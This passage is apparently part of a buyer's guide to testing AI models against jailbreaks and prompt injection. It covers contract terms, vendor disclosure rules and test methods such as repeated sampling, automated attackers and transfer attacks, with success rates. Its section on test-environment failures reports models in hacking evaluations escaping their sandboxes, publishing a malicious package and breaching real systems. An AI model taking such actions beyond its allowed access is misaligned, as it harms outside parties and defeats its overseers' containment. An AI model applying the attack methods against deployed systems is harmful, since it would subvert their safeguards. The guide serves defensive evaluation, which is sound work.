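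Rankings are sometimes safer to rely on than absolute rates, but testers can disagree on them too. Reflection and PromptArmor both found GLM-5.3 more resistant than Beam, but they disagree on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Reflection's first test measured a rate of 17.9% for DeepSeek, far worse than Beam's, while PromptArmor measured 49.5%, far better than Beam's. PromptArmor tested a build labelled 0731 and Reflection may have tested another, which could explain part of the reversal. A buyer can put more weight on a ranking when testers with different attacks and interests agree on it.

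### What doesn't carry over to the buyer's system

Even a careful evaluation covers one version of a model, with the servers and software used in the test. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because further training can strengthen or weaken a model's resistance to attacks. They are also weak evidence about GLM-5.2 when a hosting company compresses it differently or adds its own instructions.

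Reflection's report shows how much the surrounding software can matter. Mirror, Reflection's own agent software, includes a short policy that tells the model to treat content from tools as data and to ignore any instructions in it. With the policy switched on, Beam's rate in the first test fell from 3.1% to 0.3%, and the rate for another model, Inkling 1T, fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. A buyer that downloads Beam and runs it in different software won't get the policy automatically, but can copy the wording, which Reflection has published. These reductions don't show that the policy would stop an attacker who knew about it, because Reflection used the same fixed message throughout.

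The buyer's tools matter as well. The agents in HijackEval handled email, calendars and documents. If a buyer's agent also browses the web, runs code or pays suppliers, attackers have routes and goals that CAISI didn't test. If a recruitment agency gives GLM-5.2 a folder of CVs, its setup is fairly close to CAISI's, because the attack would arrive in a document. But the agency would want to know whether a hidden instruction can change a candidate's ranking, which is a different goal from stealing a login code.

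Government testing doesn't replace buyers' own checks. As Raconteur points out, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the counterpart to CAISI, does not assess how a model will affect a specific organisation or advise buyers on how to deploy it safely.

### A less reliable public supply

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that internal testing continued. The GLM-5.2 assessment has a cover date of 8 July, so at least one more report came out after that instruction.

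On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. For now, buyers have the older reports, which cover models that developers are steadily replacing.

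UK AISI is larger than CAISI and has usually tested leading models before release. Some of that work appears in developers' system cards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. These findings make system cards more valuable, but readers often get them as summarized by the developer.

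UK AISI's access to new models became uncertain in September. On the 22nd, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of Mythos.

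The White House reversed its position in October after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. As of early November 2026, UK AISI can again receive new American models for testing, while its US counterpart tests models without publishing the results. The British arrangement still depends on the developers' cooperation and on the White House not objecting again. A buyer considering one of the September models should check whether its system card describes a UK AISI test and, if it doesn't, ask the vendor about one.

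## What may a buyer test, and what can it demand from the vendor?

A buyer that wants results for its own system has to attack that system. If the vendor hosts the model, the usual terms forbid such attacks unless the vendor agrees. The law entitles most buyers to very little information about the vendor's own testing, so what they receive depends mainly on the contract.

### Getting permission

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products without prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The policy covers businesses that use the API, customers that use Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and end users of products that contain Claude. A buyer that rents Claude from a cloud host therefore still needs Anthropic's permission to run these tests, and also needs the host's permission if the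 host has its own testing rules.

Anthropic's rules on breaking into computers and networks include an exception for security research on systems that the customer owns or operates, but its clause on jailbreaking has no such exception. A retailer could reasonably conclude that it may use Claude to look for holes in its own website but needs permission before trying to jailbreak the Claude-based assistant on that website.

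OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has a broader ban, under which customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The clause makes no exception for testing. OpenAI uses the same clause in terms filed for US federal purchases, so an agency shouldn't assume it has more freedom than a private company.

Some tests fall more clearly under these bans than others. A buyer might hide an instruction in an email to check whether its assistant forwards an invented invoice to a mailbox the buyer also owns. It is unclear whether Anthropic's clause prohibits this test, because the clause refers to harmful outputs and this output harms nobody, but it also mentions prompt injection. An automated monitor may also not recognise the invoice as fake. Asking a model for working malware is much more clearly prohibited. Written permission removes the doubt in both cases.

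A customer that tests without permission could lose the service. Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate its access, although a single blocked request does not in itself count as a violation. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of the version dated 1 January 2026, lists three grounds on which OpenAI may suspend a business customer: a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or its policies, and the need to prevent harm. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* included a promise to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and let it resolve the problem first. A buyer should check whether its own contract contains that promise, because a suspension during a test could also switch off the assistant that the buyer's own customers are using.

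A separate account for testing limits that risk, but the buyer should tell the vendor about it. Anthropic prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails, and an undeclared second account full of jailbreak attempts would look like a violation.

Anthropic's jailbreak clause does not explain how to get authorisation, so a buyer will usually have to start with its account manager at the vendor or the vendor's security team. In its request, the buyer should specify the account and system it will attack, the dates, the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and who can stop the test. It should also ask the vendor to keep its normal filters on. If the vendor exempts the test account from filtering to avoid false alarms, the buyer will measure a weaker system than the one it uses. For the same reason, Anthropic's verification programmes, which adjust the safeguards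 for approved cybersecurity and life-science customers, are a poor substitute for permission to test.

Other companies may also need to agree to a test. An assistant might read email from one provider and update customer records at another, so a test would send attack text through both. A buyer that runs downloaded weights on its own machines has no vendor account to lose, but the model's licence may still restrict what the buyer does.

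### The case for a safe harbour

Outside researchers have a harder time than buyers because they have no contract to negotiate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It cites a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Developers would also promise not to close those people's accounts, since a closed account can end a research project without a lawsuit. To separate researchers from criminals, a developer could let independent bodies such as universities vouch for testers.

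Developers have reasons to be cautious. A researcher and a criminal may send identical text, and if claiming to be testing were enough to keep an account open, criminals would claim it too. A successful jailbreak can also produce dangerous instructions, whatever its author's motive. These are good reasons to check who the testers are and to set rules for storing and reporting results, but much weaker reasons to refuse a paying customer whose identity the vendor already knows and who wants to attack its own assistant with harmless goals. That customer doesn't need an industry-wide safe harbour if the vendor permits the test in writing.

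### What the law makes vendors disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to buyers that build AI systems on those models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations. The required items include acceptable uses, versions, input and output formats, the licence and information about training data, but not red-team results. Developers of the most powerful models must also attack their own models and document how they did it. They must give that document to the EU's AI Office on request, but have no duty to show it to customers.

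A buyer's rights also depend on what it does with the model. A bank that connects a hosted model to its own records and runs it as its own assistant will generally count as building a system, so it is entitled to ask for the documentation. A bank that subscribes to a finished assistant is not entitled to documentation from the model's developer. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation unless the model is among the most powerful.

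EU law will require vendors of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to give buyers instructions that state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity levels against which they tested each system. The EU has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An employer that receives a robustness figure for its recruitment tool will still need to ask which attacks the vendor tried.

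American disclosure laws focus on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets severe harms. Neither law gives customers a right to the underlying reports, and a company worried about leaks from its email assistant will learn little from either. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. Because the accord is voluntary, a customer can't use it to demand the auditor's findings.

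### The US government's rules for its own purchases

The most useful American document for buyers is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which tells federal agencies how to buy AI. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it as memorandum M-25-22. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after 30 September 2025 and to renewals of older contracts after that date. It doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products with some AI embedded, such as word processors.

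Agencies must test products "to the greatest extent practicable" before they choose one, and their contracts must let them keep evaluating the system afterwards, for example every quarter. For these independent evaluations, an agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the data the system will handle in use. The vendor should not have access to this test data, because a vendor that has seen the test questions, or the exact wording of the attacks, can tune its product to them.

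Vought requires vendors to provide the access and time that an evaluation needs. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then monitor the tests closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must also describe the vendor's testing procedures and must not stop the agency from sharing the procedures or results internally. Otherwise, a department that learned of a serious weakness could be unable to warn other departments in the agency.

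The memorandum treats some other protections as optional. It encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also consider requiring notice of new AI features.

These rules cover performance and risk in general, and the memorandum doesn't expressly authorise jailbreaks or injection attacks. An agency could have a right to evaluate a model while the vendor's standard terms forbid it from bypassing the model's safeguards. The contract should resolve that conflict by naming the attacks the agency may use.

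### What happened when agencies bought AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four departments and agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. The agencies signed the last of these contracts in February 2025, before Vought issued his instructions, so the review shows the problems agencies had without the new rules but can't show whether the rules work. GAO also warns that its sample doesn't represent all federal purchases.

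Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI products before and after purchase. NIST staff told GAO that well-defined universal tests don't exist because AI services are so varied and complex. Agencies also lacked experts. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs had too little technical knowledge to set good criteria for choosing between vendors. They also found the department's standard security language inadequate for protecting veterans' information.

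Buying an AI tool through an existing contract can limit what testing a buyer can demand. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help local communities write plans for natural hazards. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. As a result, they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. A private company could make the same mistake by clicking to add an AI assistant to an existing software subscription.

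Agencies also failed to record what they had learned. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes another FEMA case from the review. Officials told a vendor about weaknesses in its model, such as difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not document that feedback. Another agency buying from the same vendor would have had to discover the weaknesses again. GAO recommended that the four departments and agencies systematically collect such lessons, and all four agreed.

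GAO's summary table lists testing before purchase among the things that agencies "are encouraged" to do, whereas Vought writes that they "must" test where practicable. An agency under time pressure could use that qualification to skip the test. Officials told GAO that they would like ready-made contract terms that an agency has already vetted, according to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*. Such terms would also help private buyers, who can adapt Vought's provisions on hidden test data, access and reproducible results.

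### Terms worth negotiating

A large bank can ask a vendor to change its contract, but a company with 40 employees will usually have to accept the standard one. There are no reliable figures on which buyers get which terms, so the chances in this table are estimates based on vendors' standard terms and the buyer's likely bargaining power.

| Term | What it should specify | A small buyer's chances | If the vendor refuses |
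|---|---|---|---|
| Right to test | Accounts, dates and attack types, with no penalty for agreed tests | Good for a limited test, especially before signing | Ask for a trial account and permission by email |
| Summary of the vendor's assessments, under confidentiality | Attacks, attempts, successes, and the version and filters tested | Fair with a small vendor, poor with a large developer | Ask a few specific questions |
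| Notice of changes | Changes to the model, filters, instructions and tools | Fair for the model, poor for the rest | Follow the vendor's public release notes |
| Fixed version | A named version and the date on which it will be withdrawn | Good if the vendor already sells dated versions | Choose a vendor that does |
| Repair deadlines | Prompt warning, temporary protection and a date for the fix | Poor | Ask for a right to disconnect and leave |

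The best time to ask for permission to test is before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale. The permission should let the buyer choose its own methods. Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, which calls for open-ended queries at a minimum, enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. A demonstration in which the vendor picks the questions meets none of these conditions.

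A vendor's summary of its assessments can be short and still useful. For example, a vendor could disclose that it made 5,000 injection attempts against the current version with filters on, and that 60 succeeded, most of them through calendar entries. The buyer would then know to test calendar entries first. Such a summary contains no attack text, and the confidentiality terms should let the buyer share it with a hired tester, who needs it most.

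Buyers may already have some protection against changes. According to ConductAtlas, an OpenAI business customer notified of a material reduction in service may end its contract with 30 days' notice, but must decide within five business days. An update that makes a model easier to hijack might not count as one, and a buyer that has to design its tests from scratch would struggle to detect the weakness in that time. Using a fixed version of the model gives the buyer more time to test, though the vendor can still change the filters around it.

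Repair deadlines conflict with standard terms. In the earlier version of its business terms, OpenAI did not promise that its services would be secure or that it would fix defects, and it capped most liability at a year's fees. It did promise that the services would match their documentation in all material respects. Under such terms, a buyer gains more from a precise statement in the documentation, such as "the filter screens every retrieved document", than from a general assurance of strong security.

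A deadline also has to suit the weakness. A vendor can reasonably promise to fix a faulty link filter within 30 days, but no vendor can promise that its model will never again follow a hidden instruction. A confidential early warning would often help a buyer more than a deadline, because repairs can take months, as they did for EchoLeak. Vendors will resist, because a warning to thousands of customers is unlikely to stay secret. A small buyer has a better chance of getting the right to switch off an affected feature and leave the contract without a penalty.

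### Choosing a hired tester

Many buyers have no staff skilled at attacking models, so they hire a specialist. The account terms still apply when an outside company does the testing. The earlier OpenAI terms, for example, made the customer responsible for all activity under its account and prohibited it from sharing its login credentials with third parties. The vendor's written permission should therefore name the testing company and explain how it will get access.

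In February 2026, the security organisation OWASP released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a guide to choosing AI testing services and automated tools. It is meant to help buyers tell substantial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. It has separate criteria for testing simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, and advanced ones, such as agents that use tools.

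Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the criteria for choosing a tester. Good testers carry out attacks over several turns of conversation, design tests for the customer's system, find new weaknesses and have a person verify the serious ones. They also explain what each failure would mean for the business. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, claims of one-click testing or complete coverage, and a focus on what the model writes when the customer's system also takes actions. For example, a tester who reads only an email agent's replies could miss that the agent has forwarded the inbox.

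OWASP also wants measurements that a buyer can understand, such as the jailbreak success rate and the severity of leaks for a chatbot, or the rate of unsafe tool calls for an agent. A tester should explain how it calculates any severity score and keep logs it can use to replay an attack step by step. Buyers should ask how long the tester stores their data and whether it sends that data to another company's model, because a tester that uses a hosted model to generate attacks might pass confidential documents to a second vendor.

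The German security company usd broadly welcomed the guide, but its *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) argues that the division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, because even a basic chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also objects that the guide emphasises automated tools too much and focuses too narrowly on the AI, when the website, permissions and databases around it can also have weaknesses. usd sells testing by human experts, so it benefits if buyers distrust automation. Its point about whole systems is still sound, because EchoLeak depended on a link filter and a browser rule as well as on the model.

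A buyer can check most of these criteria by asking each candidate for a redacted report from a similar job and looking for an attack that only makes sense against that customer's system. If every finding could have come from a public list of jailbreaks, the buyer could run that list itself for much less money.

### When the test environment fails

A test can also harm people who aren't part of it. In several 2026 evaluations of hacking ability, developers gave AI models targets to break into, and the models were able to reach real computer systems. A commentary in SC Media by an outside contributor draws lessons for buyers from these evaluations.

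Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 such runs and found three cases in which models working in third-party test environments had reached real systems. Two of the organisations it contacted had not noticed. In one case, a model tried to solve its exercise by publishing a malicious software package to a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it.

OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real website. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and notified the affected parties.

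In another case, OpenAI ran the test in its own environment, which was supposed to be isolated. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a component that handled software packages and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better configuration would have prevented the Irregular incident, but even a correctly configured environment can have unknown flaws.

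Most buyers run much milder tests, but an agent with real tools can do damage by accident. If a tester copies a company's live address book into a test, a successful attack might send confidential text to a real customer. The tester should use invented data and accounts, give the agent no working passwords, and block outside connections in the network itself, because telling the model not to connect doesn't block anything. Before the first attack, someone should check the block by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment. Fictional targets should use web addresses ending in ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can have them. Someone should also watch outgoing traffic and be able to stop the run, in case the block has a flaw.

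The buyer also needs to be told about faults the tester discovers after the test. Suppose a testing company attacks a buyer's agent in March and finds in June, while working for another customer, that the test environment was connected to the internet. Many contracts require notice only if something goes wrong in the buyer's own engagement, so the tester might never mention it. The buyer wouldn't know that its March test could have touched an outsider's system. If the fault had also switched off a filter or stopped some attacks from reaching the agent, the buyer would be relying on a wrong result.

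SC Media proposes three contract terms to prevent this. The tester should keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its actual network access, the targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. If an environment later proves faulty, the tester should notify every customer whose runs passed through it, regardless of whose test revealed the fault. A customer should also be able to have its past runs checked for that fault. These are one commentator's proposals and not yet common practice, but they would add little work for a well-organised tester, which needs the same records to investigate its own mistakes. A small buyer that can't win all three terms should at least get a copy of the run record when the test ends, before the tester deletes its logs.

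## How can a buyer test a language model it can only query?

A buyer that can only send inputs and read outputs has the same access as most real attackers. To get a useful result, it has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, then attack hard enough that a low success rate is evidence that the model resists attacks.

Suppose a travel insurer puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about their policies. The assistant runs on a hosted model and has no tools. The insurer has written the system prompt, switched on the vendor's filter and got permission to test.

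### Planning the test

The insurer starts with the threat model. The most likely attacker is a customer with a rejected claim who wants a written promise of cover that the policy excludes. This customer can type anything into the chat window and has an evening to spend on the attack. Another attacker is a prankster who wants an offensive screenshot. Neither can see the model's weights or the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

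The insurer then sets its own rule for failure, which is that the assistant fails if it tells a customer that an excluded event is covered. This suits the insurer better than public attack lists, which mostly concern weapons, malware and similar harms. A model that resists every attack on those lists might still give customers wrong answers about their cover.

The rule should apply to the whole answer, because a model can start by refusing and then comply. Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models through a hosted interface in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. In a sample of successful attacks on one of them, Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or a lesson, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted.

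Next, the insurer fixes the configuration: the model version, system prompt, filters and sampling settings. The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a test at 0 will miss occasional failures in an assistant that runs at 1. Results can also change between versions. Franco ran the same two types of attack on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and they succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on the older model and 8.19% on the newer one. But Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

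The insurer could then write 50 attack goals covering its policy exclusions, offensive content and confidential information. It should also include 100 ordinary questions, to check that the safeguards still let the assistant answer them. The goals should cover several subjects because an average can hide a weak spot. Fable 5.1's average of 8.19% includes a 45.6% success rate for requests about psychological manipulation. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but never against either Fable model.

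After the attacks, a grader applies the rule for what counts as a failure, and a person should read at least the apparent successes. A crude check can be very misleading. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), simply repeating requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a model judged the answers.

For each attempt, the insurer should record the full input and output, the time, the configuration, the attack method, the attempt number, the verdict and whether the model returned an answer. In Franco's comparison, Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the attacks, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attacks that got an answer, an automated search succeeded about equally often against both models (9.7% and 10.1%), so Fable 5 scored better overall against that search mostly because it answered fewer attacks. Not answering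 still protects the insurer, but if a separate filter is responsible, the vendor could loosen that filter without changing the model.

### Static attack sets

A static attack set is the cheapest way to start. The tester combines each attack goal with each trick on a list of known ones, such as role-play or an unusual encoding, and sends the resulting prompts unchanged. With 50 goals and 30 tricks, this takes 1,500 queries. Because the prompts stay the same, the tester can run them again on a new version of the model and compare the results.

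Static attacks can be enough to expose a weakly protected model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. Within ten tries per request, randomly chosen known tricks broke its final version on 90% of harmful requests, while an automated attacker succeeded on 79%. Leading commercial models are much harder to break this way. Franco made almost 47,000 static attempts on each of two Anthropic models, and only 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

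### Repeated sampling

A model generates its words partly at random, so it may comply with a request that it has refused 99 times. A buyer can look for these rare failures by repeated sampling, which means making the same request many times, often with small changes.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled letters and changed capitals in harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. It complied with 41% when they tried up to 100 altered versions of each request, and with 78% when they tried up to 10,000. Running 100 versions against GPT-4o cost $9. Vendors have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but a buyer who tries each request only once can still miss what a persistent user would find.

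If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A 1% chance per try becomes 63% after 100 tries. In practice, some requests are easier than others. If half of them succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but only about 43% of requests will have succeeded after 100 tries each.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these differences between requests to predict the result of a longer attack from a shorter one:

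success rate at *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The tester estimates α from how much the number of successes varies between requests. If 20% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 60% will succeed within 1,000. In experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were wrong by less than two percentage points on average. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the formula's assumption that success rates follow a clean power law. A buyer can use the prediction as a warning but shouldn't report it as a measurement.

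Extra tries help only if they produce different answers. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of tries. A result close to 1 means that nearly every try produced a different answer.

### An automated attacker

An automated attacker learns from the target's answers. It uses three models: the target, an attacker model that writes the inputs, and a grader. For each goal, the test runs as follows:

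1. Set a budget, such as 100 queries to the target.
2. Have the attacker model propose an input, given the goal and the results of any earlier attempts.
3. Send the input to the target and save the answer.
4. Have the grader score the answer against the failure rule.
5. If the answer is a failure, record a successful attack and the number of queries used, then stop.
6. Otherwise, give the input, answer and score to the attacker model and return to step 2. If the budget has run out, record that the attack did not succeed within it.

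A score from 1 to 10 works better in step 4 than a yes or no, because it shows the attacker model which failed attempts came close. The attacker model also has to comply with requests to write attacks. Franco used open-weight models that had been modified to stop them refusing.

The maximum number of queries is the number of goals times the query budget per goal. PAIR, a common method, repeatedly revises a single input. Franco allowed it 12 rounds in each of eight parallel runs, or up to 96 queries per goal. At that setting, the insurer's 50 goals would need up to 4,800 queries to the target, plus a similar number of calls to the attacker model and the grader. The actual number would be lower because each search stops when it succeeds. Another method, TAP, develops several inputs at once and drops the weakest. When Franco used it on Fable 5.1, more than half of the successes came at the first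 of three steps.

### Why static sets understate the risk

The developer may already have trained the model against the attacks in a static set, so CAISI added an adaptive round to its test of GLM-5.2. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference adaptive attacks make. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the reported attack success rate was near zero.

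The researchers tested each defence with attacks they expected to work against it. One method trained an attacker model through trial and error, another searched for better wording, and a third used the target's internal calculations. The researchers also ran a contest for human attackers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

The table shows some of the results for prompt injection. The researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo and allowed the search up to 800 queries per scenario.

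| Target | Static attack | Automated search | Median queries when the search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

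A buyer who used only the static attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was immune. PIGuard made the search less successful, but it also stopped the models from completing many ordinary tasks, so the insurer needs its 100 ordinary questions to check for this.

Some of these attackers had more information than a query-only buyer would. The search had access to each filter's confidence score for whether an input was malicious, and some of the other attacks used the model's word probabilities. Without that information, a buyer may find fewer weaknesses.

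Research from 2026 generally also finds that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, although the gap varies. Franco's tree search succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 8.5% of cases, about 50 times the static rate but far below the rates that Nasr and colleagues reported. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Franco tested jailbreaks on newer models, gave the search only three steps and counted a success only if four out of five judge models agreed. Attackers may not need feedback, since rewriting a request once to make it more persuasive succeeded in 7.63% of cases against Fable 5.1, close to the 8.75% for the full search.

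*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B under several defences. Averaged over those defences, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the true gap may be smaller.

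Adaptive testing can also change which defence looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training the open model GPT-OSS-20B to resist attacks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against the method that did better on static attacks, and 37.0% of the time against the other method. A buyer who compares two products only on static attacks could therefore pick the one that is weaker against adaptive attacks.

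*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes two adaptive attacks that planted coordinated instructions in several of the model's inputs and succeeded in none of 30 scenarios. A buyer whose attacks all fail should try a stronger attacker model or a human attacker before relying on that result.

### Human testers

People can spot opportunities that an automated attacker misses, especially over several turns of a conversation. A tester posing as the insurer's customer could get the assistant to agree to a generous definition of "medical emergency", then ask about an excluded treatment that fits it. A filter that checks each message separately might not flag any of them.

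Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, so this result compares a large group with a single run of the software. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A buyer that hires one tester may therefore get worse results than a program would produce.

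Prize contests still attract outside attackers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new round offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. These contests give buyers general evidence about a model, but contestants won't be trying to make a travel insurer's model falsely promise cover.

Automated attackers can also hold conversations. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models over several turns, without further human help. They report 97.14% success on 70 harmful requests. That equals 68 of the 70, so they probably counted a request as a success if any attacker got any target to comply. The rate for one attacker against one target would then be lower.

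The insurer can run the static set first and fix any obvious problems, then use repeated sampling and the automated attacker. A human tester can then spend a day or two on the goals that remain unmet, starting with the attempts that came closest to succeeding.

### Attacks developed on another model

A tester can also develop attacks on an open-weight model and then try them on the purchased one, which is called transfer. Developing attacks on the tester's own computers requires no queries to the vendor and can't trigger the vendor's abuse monitoring. It also allows methods that need the weights, such as GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply.

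Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on one open model and tried the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The strings succeeded on 15% of requests. When they ran GCG directly on other models, it succeeded on 31% to 100% of requests. They did not run it directly on Qwen3-8B, so the experiment doesn't show how much the transfer lowered the success rate.

An attack developed on one model is likely to fail on another when the two models split text into different units, had different safety training or sit behind different filters. A persuasive story in ordinary language is more likely to work on both than a string of odd characters that exploits one model's calculations. Franco's results for software exploits show that even models from the same developer can have different weaknesses.

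If a product runs on an open-weight model and the vendor says which one, the buyer can develop attacks on almost the same model. Otherwise, the buyer should use attacks developed on other models as starting points for the automated attacker. If they all fail, the buyer learns that those inputs don't work, but learns very little about whether attacks developed on the purchased model would.

### Leaks of the system prompt and training data

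The insurer wrote its own system prompt, so it can easily check for leaks. It puts a few invented phrases in different parts of a test copy of the prompt, attacks the assistant and searches the answers for those phrases. A person should also look for translations and paraphrases, which a text search would miss. If a vendor wrote the prompt, the buyer has nothing to compare the answers with, but it can try to extract the prompt in several separate conversations. Wording that recurs is probably real, because a model that is making up a prompt tends to vary it.

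How much a leak matters depends on what the prompt contains. Leaking an instruction to be polite is harmless, but leaking a rule that staff approve claims below £200 without checking them would help a fraudster. The safest approach is to keep such information out of the prompt, because a user who keeps trying can eventually extract it even if the leak rate is low.

Data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples chosen for a particular job, needs a different test. Suppose the insurer wants to fine-tune the model on old customer conversations. Before training, the insurer invents 200 customer records with random policy numbers, adds 100 to the training data and leaves out the rest. Afterwards, it gives the model the beginning of each record and asks many times for a continuation. If the model completes 12 of the planted records and none of the others, it has memorised some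 of its training data. The excluded records show how often the model could succeed by guessing. It's worth planting some records several times, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

A buyer can't run this test if the vendor has already fine-tuned the model on data the buyer has never seen. If that model produces a name and address, they could belong to another customer or be invented. The buyer can ask the vendor whether it trained on customer data and whether it ran a test with planted records. General attack lists don't solve the problem, even when they include requests about training-data leaks, as Franco's does, because a judge that reads only the answer can't tell whether a record is genuine.

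### Open-source tools

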